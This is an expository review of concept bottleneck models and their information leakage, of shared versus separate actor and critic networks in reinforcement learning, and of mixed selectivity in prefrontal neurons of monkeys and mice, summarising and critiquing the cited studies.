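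The concept layer reduced errors when misleading cues changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, and the joint model misclassified 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so the concept appears on many backgrounds in training and is harder to confuse with any one background.

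### Correcting a concept by hand

Suppose f computes the grade from two concepts, each scored from 0 to 2 (the numbers are invented):

grade = 0.1 + 0.6 × narrowing + 0.7 × spurs

For one x-ray, g outputs 1 for narrowing and 2 for spurs. The result is 0.1 + 0.6 + 1.4 = 2.1, or grade 2. A radiologist notices that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets the spur neuron to 0. Changing this one concept lowers the result to 0.7, which rounds to grade 1, and she can see why the grade changed.

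Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the annotators' values. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independently trained model did best, presumably because its f had learned from true values. But a joint model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when given the correct concepts, because its f had learned to use the concept neurons' actual outputs, which no longer quite matched the concepts they were named after.

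### How the label gets into the concept neurons

A neuron for "bone spur" might output 0.90 on one x-ray and 0.97 on another. Both count as "spur present" when someone checks the concepts, but f can treat them differently. Joint training therefore favours a g that uses these small differences to encode extra information that helps predict the label, which is called *leakage*. A leaky neuron varies with the label even when its concept stays the same, so it has mixed selectivity even though the designer assigned it only one concept.

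Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by shrinking the concept layer to a single neuron. They trained a separate joint x-ray model for each of the ten concepts and compared it with an "oracle" that predicts the grade from the true value of that concept. The oracle's error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, while the joint model's ranged from 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 it reached with all ten concepts. A neuron meant to represent one clinical sign therefore carried most of the network's information about the grade.

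Margeloiu and colleagues also traced which parts of a bird photograph influence each concept neuron. The neurons for wing pattern depended on the whole bird, even in independently trained models, though the researchers caution that their tracing methods may not suit such networks. They concluded that independent training may be the only variant that works as intended.

They also judged sequential training to be close to the oracle, but in their own results its error was below the oracle's for nine of the ten concepts, which may indicate a problem. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) then showed that leakage can occur without joint training. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", both false for every remaining image. A second network then had to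 tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept probabilities. It reached 69% accuracy, whereas the true concept labels would have allowed only 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

A probability reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits, so it also carries some information about where the image lies among digits in general. The "is a 4" output correlated at −0.72 with position on the main axis along which the images vary, and that position alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. The concept network was trained without the odd/even labels, so this leakage of odd/even information came from using graded outputs, not from pressure to predict the label.

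Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent numbers and labeled a case "yes" if at least two were positive. They gave a jointly trained model neurons for the signs of the first two numbers only. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a random "yes" case ranks above a random "no" case, with ties counted as half. A model given only the true signs of those two numbers could score at most 0.875, because a "yes" would outrank a "no" in three of four equally likely pairings and tie in the fourth. Their model scored 0.999. Each of its two neurons also predicted the sign of the missing third number, with an AUC of about 0.75.

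### Measuring leakage

*Mutual information* gives a general measure. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as what the graded outputs ĉ reveal about the label beyond the yes/no concepts c:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the remaining uncertainty about the label. In the odd/even experiment, the true concepts never vary, so H(y | c) is one bit. A classifier that is right 69% of the time leaves at most 0.89 bits of uncertainty, so at least 0.11 bits leaked.

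*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses accuracy instead. It sorts the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first, and predicts the label from the first concept, then from the first two, and so on. If the learned versions of nearly irrelevant concepts predict the label better than the true versions do, they must contain other information about the label. The score averages these differences in accuracy over all the steps.

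### What the remedies cost

The obvious remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before f receives it. This *hard* version removes the difference between 0.90 and 0.97, but it can still pass on extra information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts can together capture much of the structure of the data. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes a softer variant that treats the outputs as probabilities, draws several random sets of yes/no concepts from them and averages the resulting predictions. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) instead penalise each neuron during training for retaining information beyond its own concept.

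All these methods lose whatever accuracy the leaked information provided, and how much they lose depends on how good the list of concepts is. In Koh and colleagues' results, independent training with all 112 bird concepts had an error rate about 4 percentage points higher than joint training. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports that an independently trained model with only 22 concepts classified just 47.6% of birds correctly.

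Another approach is to accept that the list is incomplete and add a *side channel*, a set of unnamed neurons that also feed f. These are meant to encode the missing information so that each concept neuron encodes only its own concept. When Mahinpei and colleagues added an unnamed neuron to the model for their three-number task, it did not reliably encode the missing sign, and the named neurons still mixed concepts. Forcing the neurons to be uncorrelated did not solve the problem either, because uncorrelated variables can still carry information about each other.

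A side channel at least makes it possible to measure how much of the decision bypasses the named concepts. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, replace the side channel's activity with something that does not depend on the input, and count how many predictions stay the same. A score of 100% means that the side channel never changes the answer. (Their example gives a 95% interval of 58% to 62% for a score of 60% on 1,000 inputs. The inequality they cite actually gives about 56% to 64%.)

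Debot and Marra tested several designs on photographs of celebrities and on a task of adding two handwritten digits. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on digit addition, where the concepts identify the digits and so determine the sum. The networks could have relied entirely on the concepts, but training did not reward this.

Adding a penalty for reliance on the side channel fixed this in some cases with little loss of accuracy. On the celebrity photographs, the accuracy of a model with a linear f fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%. Before the penalty, many of the largest weights for the label "young" belonged to unnamed neurons, and afterwards to concepts such as grey hair. On digit addition, however, linear models could be accurate or independent of the side channel but not both. A linear f cannot compute even "exactly one of these two concepts is true", so the side channel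 had to supply combinations of concepts that f could not form. Using a simple, readable f can therefore make the decision depend less on the named concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage. He thinks each concept should have its own place in the layer, where a correction can change it without destroying the layer's other information. He adds to the training loss the error in predicting the label when every concept neuron is set to its true value. This encourages f to rely on those neurons for the concepts, and g to put other useful information elsewhere.

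He tested this on the 22-concept bird task with a hybrid model that had 22 concept neurons and 500 unnamed ones. It classified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for the model without leakage, and predicted the concepts about equally well. It also responded well to corrections. In another experiment, he added the extra term to an ordinary network and overwrote 22 of its neurons with the true concept values during training, without explicitly training it to predict concepts. Those neurons came to predict their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81, so intervening on neurons during training is apparently enough to make them represent concepts.

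To see whether the hybrid uses concepts the same way as the leak-free model, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five neurons with the largest weights for each species. The two models shared 4.31 of the five on average. Two leak-free models from different random starts shared 4.45, and a hybrid without the extra term shared only 2.01 with the leak-free model. Five neurons drawn at random from the 22 named ones would share about 1.1 with the leak-free model's five.

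This is good evidence that the named concepts keep their roles, but not that they determine most of the decision. Five hundred small weights can add up to a large influence without any of them reaching the top five. The accuracies suggest that this happens here, since at least 35% of the hybrid's correct answers were for birds that the leak-free model got wrong. Debot and Marra had already pointed out that a model can respond well to corrections while its side channel carries much of the information for the task. Espinosa Zarlenga is right that a leak-free model that gets half the birds wrong is of little use, but the concepts in his hybrid only partly explain its answers.

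### Policies and language models with a concept layer

A concept layer can also sit inside a reinforcement-learning agent, between its observations and its actions. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) built such agents for a cooperative cooking game. Joint and sequential training produced about the same reward, and replacing the agents' concept estimates with the true values made performance very slightly worse. The paper interprets this drop as a sign of some leakage, though agents that learned from imperfect estimates might perform worse with perfect ones even without leakage.

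*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains its concepts first and its policies afterwards. The concepts are at least 95% accurate in the games Pong and Boxing and in a grid world. But the policies receive graded scores instead of yes/no values, "to preserve information". Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage under these conditions, so the high concept accuracy does not show that the policy uses only the concepts.

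*Prism* (2026) adds a concept layer to a policy that plays Go and reports no measurable loss of performance. The policy won every game against the program GnuGo. Making it move at random whenever concept 16 was active (15.4% of positions) cut its win rate to 51.8%. Doing the same for concept 47 (33.0% of positions) lowered the win rate by only 9.4 points, so how often a concept is active does not reliably indicate its importance. This ablation changes the moves but not the concept itself, so it identifies the situations in which good play matters without showing what the neurons represent there. The paper also describes 51.8% as close to the level of a random player, which suggests that GnuGo was a weak test of the policy.

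Designs for language models vary more. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) reviews several, including Text Bottleneck Models, which classify a text through concepts in ordinary language, often proposed by another language model. Many earlier designs depend on a fixed list of concepts or have a single concept stage near the output. The paper's own design instead learns concept dimensions at several layers and feeds summaries of them to the final predictor. This avoids the problem of an incomplete list, but a learned dimension has no agreed meaning until someone interprets it. By Debot and Marra's definition, these dimensions would count as a side channel, and none of the decision would pass through *named* concepts.

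*From Found to Designed* (2026), a position paper on building concepts into language models, describes its own survey of the possibilities as "almost certainly incomplete". Debot and Marra tested their score only on images and suggest language as a next step. Missing concepts are likely to be a harder problem in language. A model that sorts reviews into positive and negative might manage with a few dozen concepts, but a chatbot's next word can depend on almost anything in the conversation, and a list that covered all of it would be too long for anyone to annotate.

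## Reinforcement-learning agents with shared or separate actor and critic

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent receives an observation, takes an action and sometimes gets a reward. Many of these agents have an *actor*, which turns the observation into a probability for each action, and a *critic*, which predicts how much reward the agent will collect from then on, counting later rewards for slightly less. The actor's output is a decision, while the critic's output, called the *value*, assesses the situation and so serves roughly as a concept. Researchers have compared how well agents learn when the actor and critic share most of their neurons and when they share none.

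The agent needs the critic mainly during training. Suppose the critic predicts 5 more points and the agent's next action leads to 7. The difference of 2 is the action's *advantage*, and training makes that action more likely. Without the prediction, 7 points might reflect a good action or just a good position, and the learning signal would be much noisier.

### One body with two heads

In the shared design, a single body of layers processes the observation, and two small "heads" compute the action probabilities and the value from its last layer. A common training algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimisation). With the settings used by Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, PPO minimises:

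loss = actor loss + 0.5 × critic loss − 0.01 × entropy

actor loss = −average of min(r × A, clip(r) × A)

critic loss = average of (V − R)²

Here A is the advantage, and r is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The clip keeps r between 0.8 and 1.2, so one batch of experience cannot change the agent's behaviour too much. V is the critic's prediction, and R is an estimate of the reward that followed. Entropy measures how evenly the actor spreads probability across actions, and the last term keeps the agent trying different ones.

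Each head has its own weights, but both the actor loss and the critic loss change the weights of the body. The *gradient* of a loss is the direction in which changing the weights raises it fastest, and training takes a small step the opposite way. Take two weights in the shared body, and suppose the actor's gradient is g_A = (1, 1) and the critic's is g_C = (−4, 1). (The numbers are invented.) Their dot product is −4 + 1 = −3, and a negative product means that a step that helps one hurts the other. If the critic loss has weight c, a step of size η changes the actor loss by about:

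−η × g_A · (g_A + c g_C) = −η (2 − 3c)

With c = 0.5, the actor loss falls by 0.5η, a quarter as much as it would without the critic. With c above ⅔, the actor loss rises. A smaller c reduces this *gradient interference* but slows the critic's learning.

The actor's and critic's gradients can also point in the same direction. A neuron that detects an approaching enemy helps both to choose a move and to predict the score, so training either head can improve the shared layers for the other. Sharing helps overall if this benefit is larger than the harm from conflicting gradients.

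### AlphaGo Zero's combined network

The best-known result in favour of sharing comes from the board game Go. DeepMind's earlier programs had one network to suggest moves and another to predict the winner. AlphaGo Zero merged them, which DeepMind (2017) presented as a way to train and evaluate the program more efficiently. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the loss for one position as:

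loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term of the loss compares the predicted result v with the actual one, z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second compares the network's move probabilities p with the probabilities π that the program found by searching possible continuations. The third keeps the weights θ small.

Silver and colleagues tested the effect of combining the two networks by training four versions on the same fixed set of games. The versions used either separate or combined networks, and either the older layer design or a newer one. Each version then guided the same search program, with five seconds per move. Combining the networks raised playing strength by about 600 Elo points, a lead that corresponds to winning about 97% of games.

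The combined network was better at predicting the results of professional games but slightly worse at predicting professional moves. This does not mean it chose worse moves, because the same researchers found that a network trained on human games predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did but played much worse.

Silver and colleagues attribute the gain partly to faster computation but mostly to training on both objectives, which pushes the network towards a representation that serves both. The matches cannot show how much each contributed, because a combined network computes both outputs in one pass and can therefore search more positions in five seconds. Matches with an equal number of positions per move would have isolated the effect of the representation.

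The policy and value heads can disagree even when they share a body. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* tested AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, on a game small enough to check every legal position. In many positions, the policy head picked a winning move while the value head predicted a loss, sometimes with high confidence. Search made up for these errors, and the program played considerably worse without it.

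Small networks may also lack the capacity to learn both policy and value. In *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020), an AlphaZero-style network with under a million parameters failed to learn the value in 200 passes through the data, and repeated attempts never produced one that learned both. But other designs of similar size predicted moves better, so sharing may not have been the main problem.

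### Separating the training

The results in favour of separation come mostly from Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others.

Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, wanted to avoid interference without losing the benefits of shared features. They also saw a second problem with a shared network, which is that it practically forces the actor and critic to train on the same data the same number of times. Their algorithm, PPG, alternates between two phases:

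1. In the *policy phase*, the actor and critic train as two separate networks.
2. After every 32 rounds of this, in the *auxiliary phase*, the actor's network learns to predict the value through an extra head. A penalty on any change in the action probabilities keeps the actor's behaviour nearly the same.

The extra head exists only to shape the actor's neurons, and the agent never uses its predictions. PPG needed less experience than PPO to learn in nearly every game. One pass over each batch was about right for PPG's actor, whereas PPO did best with three. Cobbe and colleagues infer that PPO's extra passes help only because its critic needs more training. More frequent auxiliary phases made results worse, and they suspect interference was the cause.

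"Phasic Policy Gradient" (PPG) also tested a single-network version, which blocks the critic's gradient from reaching the shared body during the policy phase and lets it through during the auxiliary phase. This version did almost as well as two networks. Most of PPG's advantage therefore seems to come from *when* the critic's gradient changes the body, and an agent can get that advantage while its actor and critic share nearly all their neurons.

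Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, make a different argument, that predicting value requires information the actor is better off without. In the Procgen game Ninja, the agent gets 10 points for reaching a goal on its right. They show two levels whose opening scenes differ only in colours and background patterns. The correct action is the same in both, but one level takes 24 steps to finish and the other takes 50. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.999, the opening scenes are worth 9.76 and 9.51 points.

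The layout of the opening scene doesn't show how long the level is, so a critic can predict values accurately only by recognising the level, for instance by learning that a black background means a short level. If the actor uses the same neurons, it may also come to rely on the background and then fail on new levels.

Giving the actor its own network did not work by itself. Cobbe and colleagues had tried this with PPO, and Raileanu and Fergus describe the results as drastically worse, with no sign of progress on many games. They explain that the actor's own learning signal is sparse and noisy, so its network needs a second training task to learn useful visual features. Their method, DAAC, uses separate networks and also trains the actor's network to predict each action's advantage, which depends less than the value on how much of the level remains. A second version, IDAAC, also trains the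 actor's network to produce features that don't reveal which of two observations came first in an episode.

They trained on 200 levels of each game and tested on the full range of levels. The scores are averages over all 16 games and 10 runs, on a scale where PPO with a shared network scores 100:

| Method | Extra task for the actor's network | Training levels | Full range of levels |
|---|---|---|---|
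| PPG | Predict value, in separate phases | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | Predict advantage | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | Predict advantage and hide the order | 132.2 | 163.7 |

Raileanu and Fergus write that their methods beat all others on both sets of levels, but PPG scored higher on the training levels. IDAAC's lead over DAAC is small compared with the standard deviation of about 6 points.

The most useful comparison is with a version of DAAC that keeps the actor and critic in separate networks but trains the actor's network to predict value instead of advantage. This version did worse than DAAC on new levels of the four games tested. So what the actor's neurons had to represent affected performance on new levels even when the critic had its own network.

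Another of their arguments is weaker. They trained PPO agents whose actor and critic shared a network on between 200 and 10,000 levels, and found that the agents with the least accurate critics did best on new levels. But training on more levels makes values harder to memorise and improves generalisation, so the correlation would arise even if the critic did not harm the actor.

### What separated actors and critics represent

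These studies inferred what the networks represent mostly from scores, whereas Garcin and colleagues measured it. They trained PPO, PPG and DCPG on all 16 Procgen games, once with a body shared by the actor and critic and once with separate bodies, using 200 training levels and 25 million steps per game. DCPG, from Moon, Lee and Song (2022), *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, is a variant of PPG that trains the critic on delayed targets. Garcin and colleagues also ran experiments on four simulated control tasks with distracting videos playing over the picture.

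After training, they sampled 4,096 moments of play per agent and recorded the activity of the layer that feeds the heads. They estimated the mutual information between this activity and four things. The table gives the change for PPO when the actor and critic have separate bodies, compared with a shared one:

| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
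| The reward still to come | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two successive observations | +23% | −48% |
| Which activity pattern follows which | −96% | +324% |

The actor became better at representing actions and lost nearly all information about how one moment leads to the next. The critic changed in the opposite way and gained much more information about the level and the course of the game. Actors and critics differed in the same directions in PPG and DCPG.

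The separation was far from complete. Garcin and colleagues estimated how much of the information available in the observations each network kept. PPO's separate critic kept 86% of the information about actions, compared with almost 100% for the actor. The actor kept 52% of the information about the level, compared with 88% for the critic. This gap was smaller in PPG, where the actor kept 76% and the critic 82%, probably because PPG also trains its actor to predict value.

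The estimates are also rough. They are based on distances between each activity pattern and its nearest neighbours, and some implied that a network held more information than its input, which is impossible, so the researchers capped those shares at 100%. The estimates are better read as a measure of how easily information can be recovered from the activity than of how much the activity contains.

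To explain the split, Garcin and colleagues describe an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. Accepting a defective part ends the episode. The actor needs only two states, "accept" and "reject", to choose correctly. The critic needs one state for each possible value, and the value depends on how many parts remain. An agent with access only to the critic's state could not distinguish good parts from bad ones, so its best policy would be to reject everything.

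In this example, the ideal actor keeps the decision and discards every concept it was based on, including the shape of the part. The researchers conclude that one shared representation will generally not be optimal for both actor and critic, partly because their definition requires an optimal representation to be as small as possible. A large enough shared layer could contain both sets of states and let each head ignore what it does not need. Their argument is stronger when the network is small or when training fails to teach the heads what to ignore.

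They also prove an upper limit on how much worse the agent can do on new levels than on its training levels:

gap ≤ √(2D² × I / N)

I is the information about the level in the actor's representation, N is the number of training levels, and D is the bound on the size of the values. If I falls by 20%, as it did for PPO, the limit on the gap falls by about 11%. The actual gap could be well below the limit, so the limit explains why less information about levels might help but not how much it helped.

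### Effects on learning and exploration

PPO scored higher on both the training levels and new ones when its actor and critic were separate. Garcin and colleagues tested larger versions of both designs to check whether the separate design's extra neurons explained the improvement. The separate agent still beat a shared agent with four times as many parameters.

The two agents also had different training schedules, however. The shared PPO agent made three passes over each batch of data, while the separated agent made one pass for the actor and nine for the critic. Cobbe and colleagues had already found that PPO's critic benefits from extra training, so the schedule may explain some or all of the improvement. A fairer test, modeled on the single-network version of PPG, would give a shared PPO agent's critic the same extra training while keeping the added gradients from changing the shared layers.

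Other experiments changed what the actor represents while keeping the networks separate. Adding a task called MICo, which makes distances between activity patterns match differences in value, raised the share of level information in PPO's actor from 52% to 85% but generally lowered scores. Randomly altering the pictures during training raised scores for all three algorithms. Learning to predict how the game unfolds mostly helped PPG and DCPG, which train on larger and more varied batches. The researchers suggest that the actor benefits from learning almost anything that holds across levels, and that the choice of task matters less. That could also explain why PPG does well even though it teaches its actor about value.

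A separate critic also affects which situations the agent explores. It influences PPO's actor only through the advantage, yet the actor's information about future reward rose by 37% when the two were separated. The actor kept nearly the same share of the available information, 89% with a shared body and 90% with separate ones. The increase came from the input, because the agent reached situations whose images revealed more about future reward. Garcin and colleagues conclude that the critic steers the agent towards experience that makes the critic's own predictions easier.

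This usually hurt performance. Adding MICo to the critic improved its value predictions but lowered the agent's scores. Combining it with advantage prediction for the actor raised scores sharply, although advantage prediction alone had made little difference. So the actor and critic can strongly affect each other even when they share no neurons.

### Why the verdicts differ

Sharing a network between the actor and critic is more likely to help when value depends on features the actor also needs. A Go agent sees the whole board, and the board works the same way in every game. Whether a group of stones will survive affects both the best next move and the result, so the actor and critic need many of the same features. A Procgen agent often sees only part of a level, and it can predict its reward precisely only by memorising training levels that will not appear in the test.

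The actors also learn from different signals. AlphaGo Zero's actor gets a full set of target probabilities for every position, while a Procgen actor learns from noisy rewards. This might make sharing a network with the critic more useful in Procgen, and Cobbe and colleagues found sharing critical there for PPO. They note that separate networks often work well when the input is simpler than an image.

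Their finding conflicts with that of Garcin and colleagues, whose separated PPO agents did better than shared ones on the same games. Garcin and colleagues cite both earlier studies as showing that full separation helps, but in both, separation failed until the actor was given an extra task. The nine passes for the critic may be why separation alone worked in 2025, but none of these studies tested this.

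Researchers still use separate actor and critic networks when they want agents to handle new tasks. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) trains an agent to decide which optimisation method to use and for how long. It adopts DAAC's separate networks and advantage head on the same reasoning as Raileanu and Fergus, that a shared representation would pick up details of particular tasks. The design has therefore spread to a quite different problem, but adopting it does not test it again.

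### Value as a stand-in for a concept

The value a critic estimates depends on how well the agent will play from a given position, so the correct value rises as the agent improves, even though the picture is the same. This differs from an ordinary concept such as "this square is occupied", which is true or false whatever the agent does. The identity of the level is closer to an ordinary concept, but the actor is better off ignoring it. An actor might still need to share neurons with concepts such as "enemy on the left", but none of these experiments measured that.

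A benefit from separate networks also doesn't show how a shared network uses its neurons. Garcin and colleagues measured mutual information for a whole layer, and the result could be the same whether half the neurons served each head or every neuron served both. In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) examined the shared body of an agent that controls a robotic gripper. They reduced the activity of its 64 output neurons to three dimensions and found that moments with similar rewards lay close together. But an untrained network showed a similar arrangement when its input was a compressed version of the picture. The reward depends on how close the gripper is to the object, so the arrangement may come from the input rather than from learning to predict value.

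An experimenter could test the neurons in a body shared by the actor and critic with a two-by-two design that varies action and value independently. The opening scenes of the Ninja levels would supply half of the test, because they call for the same action but differ in value. The other half would need scenes that have equal value but call for different actions. Researchers have come closer to such a test with neurons that track value in language models, and with plans in an agent that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban.

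## Categories and choices in single neurons of animals

Neuroscientists who record from animals also have to separate what a neuron represents from what the animal does, and they have found several ways to vary the two independently. These neurons are biological cells that send brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a neuron's activity is its firing rate in spikes per second. Electrodes record only a small sample of the cells in a brain area, so researchers can estimate how common each kind of response is but cannot count every shared neuron.

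A trial involves three variables: the category of the stimulus, the animal's judgement of it, and the movement that reports the judgement. If a monkey always looks right to report rightward motion, the three variables match on every correct trial. A neuron that fires more on correct rightward trials could be tracking any of them.

### A judgement before an eye movement

Charlton and Goris (2024), in *Abstract deliberation by visuomotor neurons in prefrontal cortex*, separated judgement from movement by varying which eye movement reported each judgement. Two macaque monkeys judged whether a striped patch was tilted clockwise or counterclockwise from vertical. Shortly before the patch appeared, two tilted lines appeared on opposite sides of the screen, and the monkey answered by looking at the line that tilted the same way as the patch. The lines swapped sides at random, so either judgement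 could require looking left or right.

The monkeys could have decided on the tilt first and then looked at the matching line. Or, since they had already seen the lines, they could have used the evidence to choose directly between looking left and looking right. The researchers recorded from the prearcuate gyrus, a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps to select eye movements, so activity there could well have reflected a direct choice between movements.

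They measured how strongly each unit (what an electrode picks up as one neuron) distinguished between the two reported categories and between the two directions of movement. The signal to move came when the patch and the fixation mark disappeared.

| | Monkey F | Monkey J |
|---|---|---|
| Units recorded | 126 | 363 |
| Category selectivity peaked before the go cue | 83 (66%) | 243 (67%) |
| Movement selectivity peaked after the go cue | 79 (63%) | 239 (66%) |
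| Correlation between the two peaks | 0.36 | 0.55 |

Most units encoded the category first and the movement later. Units that were strongly selective for one also tended to be strongly selective for the other, so the two variables shared neurons. Part of that correlation may arise because some units give cleaner signals and therefore score higher on every measure of selectivity.

The tilt that made a unit fire more had no obvious relationship to the direction that made it fire more. Shared neurons can therefore carry the two variables along separate directions in their combined activity, as n1 and n2 did for harm and refusal. In the recordings, the angle between these two activity directions stayed close to 90 degrees. Charlton and Goris note that they designed the task to produce this angle if the monkeys' choices were unbiased, so the angle is weaker evidence of separate processing than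 the timing.

They also used the activity in each 50-millisecond slice to predict the monkey's judgement and its movement. The category signal started to rise within 150 milliseconds of the patch appearing, and it rose before the movement signal in 33 of 52 averaged traces from monkey F and 55 of 64 from monkey J. It was larger for correct judgements of steeper tilts, whereas the movement signal looked much the same regardless of how strong the evidence was. In some blocks of trials one tilt was more common, and the monkeys' judgements were biased towards it. Across sessions, the bias in the category signal correlated with the monkeys' bias at about 0.6, while the correlations for the movement signal were close to zero.

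The pattern held for patches that were exactly vertical and had no correct category. Charlton and Goris's "category" is therefore the monkey's judgement of what the patch is. This judgement lies somewhere between a concept and a decision, because it also determines which line the monkey will look for.

The evidence that judgement and movement develop in a strict order is stronger in monkey J than in monkey F. A model in which they develop together fitted better than the sequential model in only 1 of monkey J's 16 sessions, but in 8 of monkey F's 13. Earlier studies of other brain areas, using similar tasks, found that monkeys weighed the movements directly. Charlton and Goris list several differences that could explain the contrasting results, including training, since their monkeys learned to report flexibly before they became experts at judging tilt. The separation of judgement from movement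 may therefore depend partly on how an animal learned the task.

### Withholding or changing the response

In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, Viswanathan, Stein and Nieder (2024) had two monkeys judge whether two successive displays of 1, 3 or 9 dots showed the same number. The monkeys could not plan a response while judging, because the cue for how to answer, a coloured square, appeared a second later. Red meant releasing a bar if the numbers differed and holding it if they matched, and blue meant the reverse.

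Of 691 neurons in the prefrontal cortex, 117 distinguished "same" from "different", and 68 of those (58%) responded to nothing else tested. Neurons that responded to numbers were less selective, since only 39 of the 115 that responded to the first number (34%) and 28 of the 83 that responded to the second (34%) responded to nothing else.

There were 147 number neurons, counting those in both groups only once. If number and decision responses were independent, about 117 × 147 / 691 = 25 neurons would respond to both. Up to 49 did, about twice as many, although most decision neurons were pure.

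Viswanathan and colleagues then trained a classifier to tell "same" from "different" using trials with only two of the three numbers, for example 1 and 3. It performed well above chance on trials that included the third, so the population had a direction for the decision that did not depend on the particular numbers. The numbers had no such common code, since a classifier trained on the first number failed on the second. The activity that carried the decision was not fully at right angles to the activity that carried the numbers, which the researchers suggest may let the two interact.

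However, "same number" is a property of the two displays, and it doesn't determine a movement until the coloured square appears. The monkeys' judgements matched this property about 90% of the time, so the 68 pure neurons may be concept neurons for sameness as much as decision neurons. The results also don't rule out that these cells play a part in movement. Only one neuron was selective for the action, but the analysis stopped 0.2 seconds after the square appeared, and the monkeys' median release times were between 0.26 and 0.35 seconds.

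Another approach is to keep the categories and teach the animal a new response. In *Mouse prefrontal cortex represents learned rules for categorization*, Reinert, Hübener and colleagues (2021) trained mice to sort striped patterns by the angle or the spacing of the stripes. The mice licked for one category ("Go") and not for the other ("NoGo"). Almost no neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex distinguished the categories before training, and about 10% did afterwards.

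Neurons that fired more for the Go category also responded to licking and reward, while neurons that fired more for the NoGo category responded significantly only to the category. The researchers then changed the task so that mice licked right for the old Go category and left for the old NoGo category. Some neurons kept their category selectivity. The NoGo neurons are better evidence of category selectivity because the mice now had to move in response to patterns that had previously required no movement. But there were only 48 NoGo neurons in this experiment, compared with 407 Go neurons, so most neurons that looked like category neurons in the original task could also have been tracking the lick or the reward.

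### Why mixed neurons can be useful

The term *mixed selectivity* comes from work on the prefrontal cortex by Rigotti and colleagues (2013), *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*. The usual argument for mixed selectivity is about what later neurons can compute by adding up their inputs. A matching task illustrates this argument.

A monkey sees one pattern, remembers it, and then sees another. Let S be +1 or −1 for the category of the first pattern and T be the same for the second. The patterns match when S × T = +1. Suppose that some neurons respond only to S and others only to T, and that a later neuron should be active, meaning above zero, when:

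w₁S + w₂T + b > 0

The two matching cases require w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0, and adding these gives b > 0. The two nonmatching cases require w₁ − w₂ + b < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, which gives b < 0, so no weights can satisfy all four conditions. Neurons that respond to S + T or S − T do not help, because a weighted sum of them is also a weighted sum of S and T. The earlier two-neuron example of harm and refusal has this kind of *linear* mixing.

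*Nonlinear* mixing, in which the effect of one variable on a neuron depends on the value of the other, does help distinguish matches from mismatches. If one neuron fires only when S and T are both +1, and another fires only when both are −1, the sum of their responses is 1 for every match and 0 for every mismatch.

The four combinations of S and T can be split into two equal groups in three ways: by S, by T, or by whether they match. A later neuron can read out the first two splits from purely additive neurons, and nonlinear neurons make the third possible as well. Eight combinations can be split equally in 35 ways. *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* (Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, 2022) describes the advantage of a high-dimensional representation as letting linear classifiers read it flexibly. *New insights on single-neuron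 selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues, 2022) reviews other proposed benefits, including fewer errors when activity is noisy.

With nonlinear mixing, a readout of T learned at one value of S may fail at the other. For example, a neuron that fires only when S and T are both +1 distinguishes the values of T when S is +1, but does not fire at all when S is −1.

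The same arithmetic applies to Charlton and Goris's task, where the correct movement depends on both the judgement and which side each line is on. Tasks that separate category from movement in this way therefore require nonlinear mixing somewhere in the brain, so experiments that use them may lead us to overestimate how much of it an animal uses when each category has a fixed response.

### Evaluation, decision and movement in three areas

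In *Distributed functions of prefrontal and parietal cortices during sequential categorical decisions*, Zhou, Rosen and colleagues (2021) gave two monkeys a matching task of this kind. The patterns were fields of dots moving in one of six directions, which the monkeys had learned to group into two arbitrary categories. A monkey released a lever if the second pattern matched the category of the first. If it didn't match, the monkey held the lever until a third pattern appeared, which always matched, and then released it. Both kinds of trial ended in the same movement, but at different times.

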